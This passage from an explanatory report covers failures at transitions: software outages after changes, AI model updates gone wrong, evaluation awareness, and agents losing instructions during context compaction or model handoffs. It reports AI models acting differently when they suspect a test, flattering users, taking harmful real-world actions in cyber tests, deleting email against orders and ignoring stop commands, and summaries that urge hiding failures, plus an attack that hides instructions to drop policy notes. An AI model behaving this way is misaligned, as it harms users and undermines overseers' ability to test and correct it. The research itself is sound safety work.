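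A crash that closely follows a handover may have another cause. In 2022, NHTSA reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. On average, Tesla's level 2 system, Autopilot, had given up control less than a second before impact. The failure had begun during automated driving, and by the handover the driver could do almost nothing, so calling these handover crashes would be misleading. Counting them as manual driving crashes because the automation was off at impact would be even more misleading.

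Collecting more takeovers would help, but we would need very many of them. Wang and Zhou's recordings cover the ten seconds after each handover, about 46 hours in total, or 2,700 miles if the cars averaged 60 mph. American drivers have roughly two police-reported crashes per million miles, so we would expect about 0.005 crashes in that distance. If the seconds after a handover were 50 times as dangerous as ordinary driving, the expected number would still be only about 0.3.

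Far more data exist on driverless fleets, which have no driver to hand over to and so rely on falling back to a safe stop. At the start of 2026, Waymo's published safety comparison covered 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025. Waymo calculated that its cars had about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and about 80 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. Waymo did the calculation itself, but it has to report its crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check the counts. The distance is too short to conclude much about deaths, since American drivers average only a little over one death per 100 million miles.

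Waymo's fallback stops don't cause enough injury crashes to cancel out the fleet's advantage. They could still be much riskier per minute than the rest of its driving, because they take up so little time that a high crash rate during them would barely change the total. Injury counts also miss some of what goes wrong in a fallback. They exclude junctions blocked by stalled taxis, and the Cruise accident would have counted as one injury crash even if the car had stayed where it first stopped.

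## What goes wrong when software and AI models are released, updated or moved to real work?

Most outages at large online services follow a change that engineers made. Usually the new version has a fault that would have made it fail wherever it ran, or it encounters users and situations that nobody tried beforehand. The switch between versions is seldom the cause. The AI failures that companies have explained in public seem to have much the same causes. Unlike furnaces and autopilots, AI models also often recognise that they may be under test, and some then behave differently.

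### Seventy per cent of outages

Roughly 70 per cent of outages are due to changes in a live system, according to the *Introduction* to Google's 2016 book on how its site reliability engineers keep online services running. *Change Management*, a set of reader's notes, defines a "push" as any change to a service's running software or its configuration (its settings). In a 2018 companion to the book, a breakdown of thousands of Google's incident reviews shows that new programs triggered 37 per cent of the outages, new configurations 31 per cent and hardware only 2 per cent.

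Like the CSB's figure for refineries, the 70 per cent is a share of outages, not a rate ratio. Suppose the hour after each change counts as transition, and all the outages that changes cause happen within that hour. If a service makes one change a day, 70 per cent of its outages fall in 4 per cent of its time, and the rate ratio is 54. With ten changes a day, the ratio is 3.3. With 17, the hours after changes take up about 70 per cent of the day, and the ratio is 1. A service that makes a change every hour has no steady running to compare with.

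Google's figure counts outages caused by changes, not just outages that followed them, so it still has some meaning on a busy service. But investigators tend to look first for a recent change, and on a busy service they will always find one. Software also doesn't wear out. A program that gets the same inputs on the same machine will mostly keep behaving the same way, so nearly every outage requires a change of some kind. Some of the other 30 per cent of outages were also caused by changes, but not ones Google made. Shifts in users' behaviour, for example, triggered 9 per cent of outages. We would therefore expect changes to cause a high share of outages even if each change were very safe.

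A large data centre can make thousands of software upgrades a day, most of which nobody notices, according to *UpFuzz*, a Chameleon Cloud article about a tool for testing upgrades. Each upgrade is probably very safe. At 2,000 a day, one serious failure a week would mean one failure in 14,000 upgrades.

A company also could not avoid 70 per cent of its outages by leaving its software alone. Brush (2020) argues in *Move Fast to Unbreak Things* that slowing down changes after an outage makes further breakage more likely. One plausible reason is that postponed changes pile up, so the next release contains more of them and engineers have more possible causes to check when it fails. Many companies stop changes over busy holidays, but their outage rates in those weeks are not a good test of the 70 per cent figure because traffic is also unusual then.

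The share of failures attributed to changes also depends on what one counts. In one sample that Subbu Allamaraju analysed in *Incidents*, changes were the most common trigger but accounted for only about a third of the impact on customers. According to Electronic Design, there may be no good evidence that failure rates rise just after a release. Reports of banks and airlines failing after an upgrade are easy to find, but successful upgrades are rarely reported.

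### Failures that exist only during an upgrade

Some failures come from the changeover itself. In *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied 123 such failures in eight widely used distributed systems, which are programs that spread their work and data over many machines. These failures happen only during an upgrade, typically because two versions interact, so the study excludes bugs that would also appear on a clean install of the new version.

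Engineers often upgrade such a system a few machines at a time so that the service stays up. During the upgrade, machines running the old and new versions exchange messages and read each other's files. If the new version stores dates in a form that the old one can't read, the old machines may crash, even though each version works on its own. About two-thirds of the 123 failures came from such disagreements over the form or meaning of data. None of the 123 needed more than three machines to reproduce, and close to 90 per cent didn't depend on unusual timing, so a small test rig could have caught most of them if it ran both versions together.

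The study covers only upgrade failures, so it can't show what share of all outages they make up. That share may be small. Dumitraș, a computer scientist, lists four common types of upgrade fault: typing and procedural errors, misunderstood settings, missing or conflicting software that the program depends on, and errors that cut off access to stored data. Many of these faults start during the upgrade and continue after it, as when a mistyped setting does harm until someone corrects it.

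The largest outage of recent years came from an old fault that an update exposed, so it wasn't a clash between versions in this sense either. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a small data update to the computers it protects, and about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines needed repair by hand. The update relied on 21 pieces of information, but the program on those machines supplied only 20. The mismatch had been there for months without doing harm, because no earlier update had used the twenty-first. This update did, and it exposed the mismatch much as the trip at the refinery exposed a slow gas valve. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to a few machines first, the fault would still have been there, but far fewer machines would have crashed.

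### AI services that got worse after an update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened. The update combined several changes, including more recent data, better use of the model's memory of each user, and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

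OpenAI's tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. In a trial, a small number of users also seemed to like the model. A longer trial would probably not have revealed the problem, since people often give good ratings to a model that agrees with them. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company already had a written rule against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that its model specification has a whole section on the subject.

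OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours because a rollback is also a transition, and OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the withdrawn update was one of the five, the failure rate was 20 per cent, but with so few updates the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from under 1 per cent to about 72 per cent.

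In September 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explained that three faults had overlapped in the systems that run its models. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for an upcoming, much larger context window. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed traffic, and two days later the figure reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. Meanwhile, a faulty setting began putting stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

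In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers worked around a problem in which Claude occasionally dropped the most likely next word. In late August 2025 they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates their code for the chips, and Claude began choosing wrong words again.

Users complained for weeks before Anthropic worked out what was happening. The symptoms differed between sets of servers. Anthropic's tests didn't show the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

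Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, failed much faster. Late on 7 July 2025 xAI changed the code that supplied instructions to the version of Grok that answers posts on the social network X. The new instructions told it not to be afraid of offending people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The next day Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI said the change was active for 16 hours and the underlying model was not the cause. Because the instructions caused harm when combined with extremist posts, a test with ordinary questions could easily have missed the problem.

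When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately included a safeguard that would, in a narrow set of cases, alter a user's request or steer the model without telling the user. The aim was to avoid helping with the development of frontier AI models. Anthropic had announced this in its *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls it a serious mistake that Anthropic fixed within 48 hours, after a strong public reaction. The service now switches visibly to a weaker model instead. A technical test could hardly have caught the problem, because the safeguard worked as Anthropic had designed it.

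The table leaves that case out and asks of the other failures whether a clean install of the new version would have failed too.

| Failure | How long it lasted | Would a clean install have failed? |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | about 5 days | Yes |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | about a month | No |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | about 8 days | Yes |
| Wrong word choices by Claude | at least 9 days | Yes |
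| Extremist posts by Grok | 16 hours | Yes |

Only the routing error depended on two configurations running side by side. The other failures would have continued as long as the new version stayed in use. But the sample is small, and it is biased because companies are unlikely to publish accounts of failures that ended with the changeover.

### Faults that any wider use would reveal

Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before its staff could use Claude Mythos Preview in their agent tools. A team ran about twelve kinds of assessment in parallel. According to *Alignment Assessment (Part 1)*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the tests missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only in later, monitored use inside the company.

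Tests before release can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one task out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 tasks has a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing. If users then give the model a million tasks a day, it will go wrong about ten times a day. The failure rate per task is the same before and after the release, so the rate ratio is 1. But if the test found nothing, the company's incident log would show no failures before the release and about ten a day after it, which could be mistaken for strong evidence that releases are dangerous.

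A more careful rollout would limit the harm from a fault already in the model but would not make the model any less likely to fail on a given task. Companies could tell whether such a fault or the changeover is causing failures by counting failures per task in the days after a release. Failures caused by the changeover should become less frequent once it is complete, even if nobody fixes anything, while a fault that was already there should keep causing failures at the same rate until someone fixes it.

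The tasks change too. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more often than they had a year earlier. Sycophancy does more harm in a conversation about someone's marriage than in one about a spreadsheet, so the same model had become riskier to release. Real work can also be bigger than a trial. In early 2026, an email agent that had worked well on a small practice inbox deleted messages from its owner's real one.

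### Models that recognise a test

Some systems behave differently when they are being tested. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, with software that recognised an emissions test and turned up the pollution controls. AI models can now do something similar without anyone having programmed it. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be under test. If it changes what the model does, testing becomes a separate operating mode, and good results in that mode may not carry over to real work.

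The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model may often consider that it is being tested without being able to tell a test from real work. Suppose it meets equal numbers of tests and real tasks, and considers the possibility in 96 per cent of the tests and 90 per cent of the real tasks. It would then be in a test only about half the times it considered the possibility. If it did so in just 5 per cent of real tasks, that share would rise to 95 per cent. UK AISI's figure comes from a test, so it can't show which case is closer to the truth. A model may also be able to recognise a test without ever mentioning it, so *UK AISI Alignment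 Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined both how inclined models were to make the distinction and how well they could make it.

Anthropic said that suspicions of being tested appeared more often in output from Mythos 5.2 than from its other recent models, and that this made the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. The company still rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed. Gonzales (2026) reported in *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* that OpenAI has acknowledged that its own models get better at detecting tests with each generation.

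Anthropic also used tools that read a model's internal state. In 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the readings indicated that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected something it did, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes these figures and criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results for this effect.

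*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which models were given a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but with stronger safeguards, took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the share fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The result is tentative, as peralice says, because the work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task. But if the effect is general, an obvious test could understate how often Fable 5.2 takes shortcuts by a factor of about five.

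Tests can also make models look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did better in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for had a large effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

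These results are compatible with peralice's. Fable was told, in a line added to its prompt, that the test was a benchmark and that it measured behaviour, which comes close to stating the purpose. A model's behaviour may depend more on what it thinks a test is about than on whether it has noticed the test. Testers therefore can't apply a standard correction, such as assuming that every model is a little less safe in use than in tests.

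Mistaking real work for a test is more dangerous than the reverse. In 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A separate incident occurred in tests where UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Claude Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

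Claude had been misinformed in the partner's tests, but a mistaken belief about the setting explains only part of Mythos 5's behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the UK AISI test in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, and advise testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

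If tests before release are less reliable, monitoring after release has to catch more of the problems. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

### Does alignment training carry over to new settings?

A model could behave well in one setting and badly in another even if it never noticed it was being tested. Alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, can cover only a limited range of situations, and developers count on the good behaviour carrying over to the rest.

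In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far the effects of training carry over to other situations, using older Claude models and fictional dilemmas in which a model could misbehave. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on that test to about zero, even though giving advice is a different task. It also helped to train on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score, but the model did no better in separate audits.

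Relying on a single test before a release is risky. If a developer trains a model on cases that resemble the test, the model can pass without being any safer in other situations, and the developer cannot tell this from the score.

Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic in December 2026, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement without a failure rate, but it comes from a company with good reason to want the training to work. It doesn't contradict the experiments published in May, which showed that some methods can generalize but not that alignment training usually does.

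A model can also move to a new setting without a new release. A customer might connect it to a payroll system, or rewrite its instructions as xAI did with Grok, and take it outside the contexts in which training shaped its behavior. Because the version number stays the same, a count of failures per release would miss the transition.

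## Do AI agents lose instructions when their context is compacted or their work is handed over?

Agents often lose instructions about how to do a task when software replaces their history with a summary, though they usually keep the task itself. In experiments, agents that had lost a rule broke it far more often than agents that could still see it. Handing a conversation to a different model usually makes no measurable difference, and sometimes helps. But a strong model that takes over a weak model's half-finished work does worse than if it had done the whole task itself.

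### From a full context to a summary

Context compaction starts when an agent's history fills a set share of its context window. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical share as 90 to 95 per cent. The software around the model then prompts it, or sometimes a cheaper model, to summarise the work so far. The software discards the old history, and the agent continues in a fresh context that holds the summary and usually the system prompt. If that context fills up too, the process repeats, and the next summary is based partly on the last one.

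In experiments in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compaction reduced histories of 100,000 tokens, about as long as a novel, to a page or so. Under one common prompt, the summary should include whatever would help the agent continue, such as the state of the work and the next steps. An instruction like "ask me before deleting anything" is a side constraint, a user's standing instruction about how a task may be done, and it doesn't help the agent continue. A summary without it still describes the whole task, so neither the agent nor its user has any reason to think something is missing.

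### An inbox that was too big

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent to look through an email inbox. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents on one's own computer. Yue told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but added "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting email anyway. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Yue describes failing to stop it from a phone and having to run to the computer.

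Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox. According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction in the process. Neither account includes the summary that could confirm this, but it is plausible. If the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, weeks of good behaviour were no evidence of how the agent would behave after compaction.

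A lost instruction explains why the deletions started, but not why they continued. Yue's screenshot includes the messages "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", and the agent carried on after both. Those orders came after the deletions had begun, so the compaction that Yue blames could not have removed them. The software may not have passed new messages to the agent until the agent had finished what it was doing, but this is a guess.

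### Repeating the accident

Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. Their agent had a mailbox of 460 emails and tools to list, read and delete them. They asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not to delete anything until told. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and a script prompted the agent to continue but never approved a deletion.

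| Stage | Sessions with a deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction restated | 13 of 100 |

The hundred sessions came from only 20 runs. The researchers resumed each run five times from the same summary, with a different phrase each time, such as "Keep going." or "Continue." The zero therefore means no deletions in 20 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 17 per cent. But the 30 sessions with deletions must have come from at least 6 of the 20 runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

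Only 5 of the 20 summaries kept the instruction. Agents given those summaries deleted email in 2 of 25 sessions (8 per cent), compared with 28 of 75 (37 per cent) for agents given summaries that omitted it.

Compaction wasn't the only change between the first stage and the second. The prompt to continue is another obvious possible cause of the deletions, since an agent that has just suggested some could take "Continue" as permission to carry them out. The script had also told the agent to keep going before compaction, and no deletions followed, but those earlier messages could also mention how many emails the agent had yet to list, which made it clearer what to continue doing. The agent was also further through the job in the second stage. The inbox was about 157,000 tokens, so the agent could have read only about two-thirds of it before compaction, and deleting is a more natural next step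 once the reading is done.

The sessions with a restated instruction answer most of these objections. They started from the same summaries and mailboxes and used the same phrases, so the fall from 30 to 13 is good evidence that the missing instruction mattered. A lost instruction can't explain the remaining 13, because the agent had the instruction in its context. In one of them, it wrote something resembling its own approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

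### Compaction or just a long history?

A model might also stop following an instruction simply because a lot of text has come after it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember helped. Wang and colleagues separated this effect from that of compaction by giving a model the same request after either a full conversation or a summary of it. They used six side constraints, such as drafting emails but never sending them, and let the model respond freely or call a tool.

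| What the model had in its context | Complied with the constraint |
|---|---|
| Full conversation, without the constraint | 28% |
| Full conversation, with the constraint near the start | 73% |
| Summary of the conversation with the constraint | 32% |
| Summary, followed by the constraint | nearly 100% |

A long history weakened the constraint's effect. Compliance was almost 100 per cent when the constraint came just before the request, but 73 per cent with the full conversation. Compaction lowered compliance further, to 32 per cent, barely above the rate for a model that had never seen the constraint. These percentages exclude responses that were too unclear to judge, but counting all of those as compliant, or all as non-compliant, would not eliminate the difference.

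Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, made a similar comparison with seven models. Each agent received a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company, did some routine work, and then got a request that would break the rule. With the rule still in the conversation, no agent broke it in 189 attempts. After compaction, agents broke it 30 per cent of the time. Agents that had never received a rule did the forbidden thing 47 per cent of the time, so agents that lost a rule mostly moved back towards their ordinary behaviour. When the software put the rule back after compaction, violations fell to zero.

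Violation rates after compaction ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. GLM seems to do better because of how it writes summaries. In a smaller experiment with five of the tasks, GLM broke the rule in 1 of 15 attempts when it worked from its own summary and in 8 of 15 when it worked from DeepSeek's. A company that tests only the model doing the work could therefore miss the problem if another model writes the summaries.

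Compaction didn't affect rules in the system prompt, which the software left uncompacted. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules against things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. A safety test that covers only the second kind of rule would greatly understate the effect of compaction.

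The rate in everyday use is probably lower than Chen's 30 per cent, because Chen deliberately set a tight limit on the length of the summaries. In a separate test, raising the limit from 15 words to 300 increased the share of summaries that kept the rule from 23 to 88 per cent, and violations fell from 28 to 7 per cent. But attackers can make the loss more likely. Chen hid instructions in documents for the summariser to leave out policy notes to save space. This raised violations to 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had ignored a simpler version of the attack.

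### How many instructions survive

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues added one of 15 side constraints to the first user message of each long conversation, compacted the conversations, and used another model to judge whether each summary still contained the constraint. On average, the constraint survived in 17 per cent of summaries.

That 17 per cent average covers eight methods in three settings, and the results varied too much for it to be a good estimate for any particular product. Two of the methods, one that keeps only the last five turns and one that strips out words it scores as unimportant, kept almost nothing. Four summarisers built on freely downloadable models kept about 9 per cent on average. GPT-5.4-mini, tested with two prompts, kept about 50 per cent, but this ranged from 7 per cent in one setting to 98 per cent in another.

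Some settings were also more artificial than others. Retention was lowest in the chat setting, where the researchers had joined about 128 separate conversations into one. A summariser might reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as finished, although each instruction began with "For the rest of this session". But retention was low in more natural material too. In coding tasks where people had written the constraints themselves, no method kept more than 29 per cent of them.

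An agent that loses a constraint may still comply with it. In those coding tasks, one method kept fewer than 1 per cent of the constraints, yet a model working from its output still chose the compliant option 80 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent when the constraint was restored. Many constraints require what a sensible agent would do anyway, so losing them does little harm.

Users can make a constraint somewhat more likely to survive compaction. With one summariser in the tool-use setting, 36 per cent of constraints survived when they came at the start and 80 per cent when they came in the last message before compaction. Calling the constraint important or repeating it also helped, though the benefit of repetition levelled off after about 30 repeats. These measures are of little use to someone who can't tell when compaction is about to happen.

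Storing the constraints separately worked much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any side constraint to a list, which the software attached to every new summary. This preserved more than 90 per cent of constraints in all three settings, and compliance rose from about 54 per cent to between 93 and 96 per cent. The test had two possible answers, so 54 per cent is close to guessing. The method needs no change to the main model, but it seems to need some way of removing instructions that the user later withdraws, because the small model only adds to the list.

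### Good scores with missing rules

Salle and colleagues tested whether losing so much to compaction makes agents noticeably worse at long tasks. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro on three benchmarks, in which agents reproduce research papers, rebuild a program without its source code, or train a small language model. They varied how often compaction happened by changing the number of tokens that triggered it.

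Scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, hardly changed. GPT-5.4 did about as well with 15 compactions per run as with 2. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, was less robust, scoring 0.38 at reproducing papers with the earliest trigger and about 0.60 with later ones. Gemini rarely filled its context enough for its results to be informative. The researchers used only a few tasks from each benchmark, so they could have missed a small effect, especially in the training tasks, where results varied widely.

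The program-building task had three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out about one of these rules and the tenth left out about two, even though the prompt for the summaries included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist.

Some of the increase between the first summary and the tenth may come from the mix of models. Opus 4.6 left out 0.5 rules per summary, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. With the earliest trigger, Opus also compacted about 5 times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 and Codex about 28, so the tenth summaries probably came mostly from the two models that dropped more rules. But we should also expect losses to build up, because each summary replaces the last and nothing in the context can bring back a rule once it is gone. Chen found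 the same pattern in a smaller test, where violations rose from zero to 78 per cent over four rounds of compaction.

Benchmark scores don't reveal these losses because they measure the finished program. After compaction, an agent can reread its code and notes on disk and work out what remains to be done, but the rule against using the internet exists only in the conversation. Losing that rule doesn't make the program worse, and it could even raise the score, since an agent can easily pass more tests by downloading the original source code.

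Salle and colleagues found cheating, but it began before the first compaction, so rules lost in compaction can't explain why it started. Cheating could even cause the loss of rules, if an agent that is already breaking a rule is less likely to include it in its summary.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which people gave instructions along the way, and found 269 constraints that still applied when compaction happened.

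| Type of constraint | Lost in the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6% |
| How to work | 36% |
| What not to do or touch | 37% |
| All types | 19% |

Instructions about how to work and what to leave alone disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The agent can often recover a description of a feature from the code it has already written, but not an instruction to pause for review before the next phase.

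The overall survival rate of 81 per cent is far above the 17 per cent in the other experiments. The sessions came from Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, whereas most of the summarisers that Wang and colleagues tested were much smaller models. Many of the 269 constraints also described the product, and constraints of that kind are the easiest to keep. The higher figure is probably the better guide for current coding agents, although more than a third of instructions such as "don't touch the database" were still lost. A different judging model put the overall loss at about 25 per cent rather than 19, so the estimate also depends on which model does the judging.

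### Summaries that add instructions

A summary can also contain permissions or restrictions that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) cites OpenAI reports on summaries that its models wrote during training. In one case, an agent followed restrictions that its predecessor had invented. OpenAI also flagged 2.15 per cent of one model's training summaries and 0.27 per cent of another's for containing instructions to hide failures and make up missing data.

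Chu looked for the same problem in two small models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, using invented office tasks with a record of who had permission to do what. On new tasks, 1.2 per cent of Qwen's summaries and 2.4 per cent of gpt-oss's contained a restriction that the record didn't support. False approvals were rarer, at 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. The true rates could be higher, because the AI models used to confirm these cases were given only summaries that a simpler program had flagged.

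False approvals are the more dangerous kind. In one task, a colleague approved the renaming of a folder and then withdrew the approval, but the summary still presented it as valid. To measure the effect, Chu restarted each run from the moment of compaction with the false approval replaced by meaningless filler. The number of runs with unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 of 120. Replacing other sentences instead made little difference (25 of 120), and agents with the full history took no unauthorised actions. However, Chu decided to pool these runs after seeing the results, and in a later set the number fell only from 17 to 11 of 48.

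An invented restriction mostly wastes time, because the agent asks for permission it doesn't need. When Chu replaced these restrictions with filler in a test planned in advance, the number of runs that included a confirmation request fell only from 126 to 119 out of 148 (p = 0.58). A follow-up found a larger drop, but that result depended heavily on one model and a few tasks. In many cases, the agent had asked to act on the wrong target, been refused, and then written that the action needed approval. Deleting that sentence still left the next agent without the name of the right target. When Chu supplied the correct permission and target, most of the requests stopped.

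Rewording the system prompt prevented many invented restrictions. Chu replaced the sentence "Some actions need approval" with one saying that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need it. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent, and agents asked for approvals they needed about as often as before. The new wording would be risky in an office where some of the rules are unwritten.

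### Handing work to a different model

Services sometimes change models in the middle of a conversation, for example because one provider is unavailable. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had nine models take over from one another for the last reply. They compared each result with how the model that took over performed when it had also written all the earlier replies. One test asked questions about a passage, and the other added new rules about format and wording at each turn.

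The two tests covered 144 possible switches between models, and 110 made no statistically significant difference. Of the other 34, 25 improved the result and 9 made it worse. About 7 of the 144 would have reached significance by chance alone. The largest gain was 13 percentage points, when GPT-5-nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the largest loss was about 8 points, when Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from GPT-5-nano. Weak models often did better when they had a stronger model's earlier work as a good example.

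In the test with accumulating rules, 16 of the 18 significant changes were improvements. So switching models doesn't seem to cause instructions to be lost, as long as the new model receives the whole conversation. But those conversations were only three turns long, and an agent can work for hundreds of steps.

In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks. They switched between a cheap, weaker model and an expensive, stronger one from the same company partway through real software repairs. The second model always received the edited files, but the researchers varied what else it received. The table shows the percentage of repairs that passed their tests in each case.

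| | Claude, weak to strong | GPT, weak to strong | Claude, strong to weak | GPT, strong to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 61 | 59 | 55 | 64 |
| Switch, with full history | 69 | 68 | 66 | 81 |
| Switch, with the first model's summary | 72 | 69 | 67 | 80 |
| Switch, with edited files only | 72 | 80 | 61 | 75 |
| Strong model alone | 79 | 84 | 76 | 86 |

(The results for a single model differ between columns because each comparison includes only tasks that lasted long enough for a switch.)

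Bringing in the stronger model was better than leaving the weak one to finish, but with the full history it solved 10 to 16 percentage points fewer tasks than it would have alone. Removing the weak model's history recovered about a third of that shortfall for Claude and three-quarters for GPT. The stronger models apparently did worse when they had to read the weaker model's mistakes. For the Claude pair, abandoning the work and restarting with the strong model gave better results and cost less. It cost $0.90 per task, including the abandoned work, compared with an average of $1.61 for continuing with the full history.

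In the other direction, a weak model that took over from a strong one did better with the full history or a summary than with the files alone. *AgentBaton* (2026) also reports that results depended on the direction of the switch, based on switches made 30 and 75 per cent of the way through a task. When a stronger model took over, passing the history as a log file generally worked better than putting it directly into the new model's context. When a weaker model took over, the better method depended on the models and the timing of the switch.

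Part of the shortfall comes from the weak model doing some of the work, so a team of one strong and one weak model should do worse than the strong model alone even if the handover is perfect. Ganz and colleagues didn't test a model handing over to another copy of itself, which would have separated the two effects.

They also scored only whether the repaired software worked, so a second model could have ignored the user's instructions about how to work without lowering its score. Chu's small experiment with two models comes closer to testing whether a second model follows such instructions. In it, gpt-oss-20b continued from Qwen3-8B's summaries that the program had flagged for unsupported restrictions. It asked for confirmation in all 72 runs with the flagged sentences left in, and in 58 when they were replaced by filler, so a model can also follow restrictions that a different model made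 up.

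## Is an AI agent more likely to fail at some points of a task than at others?

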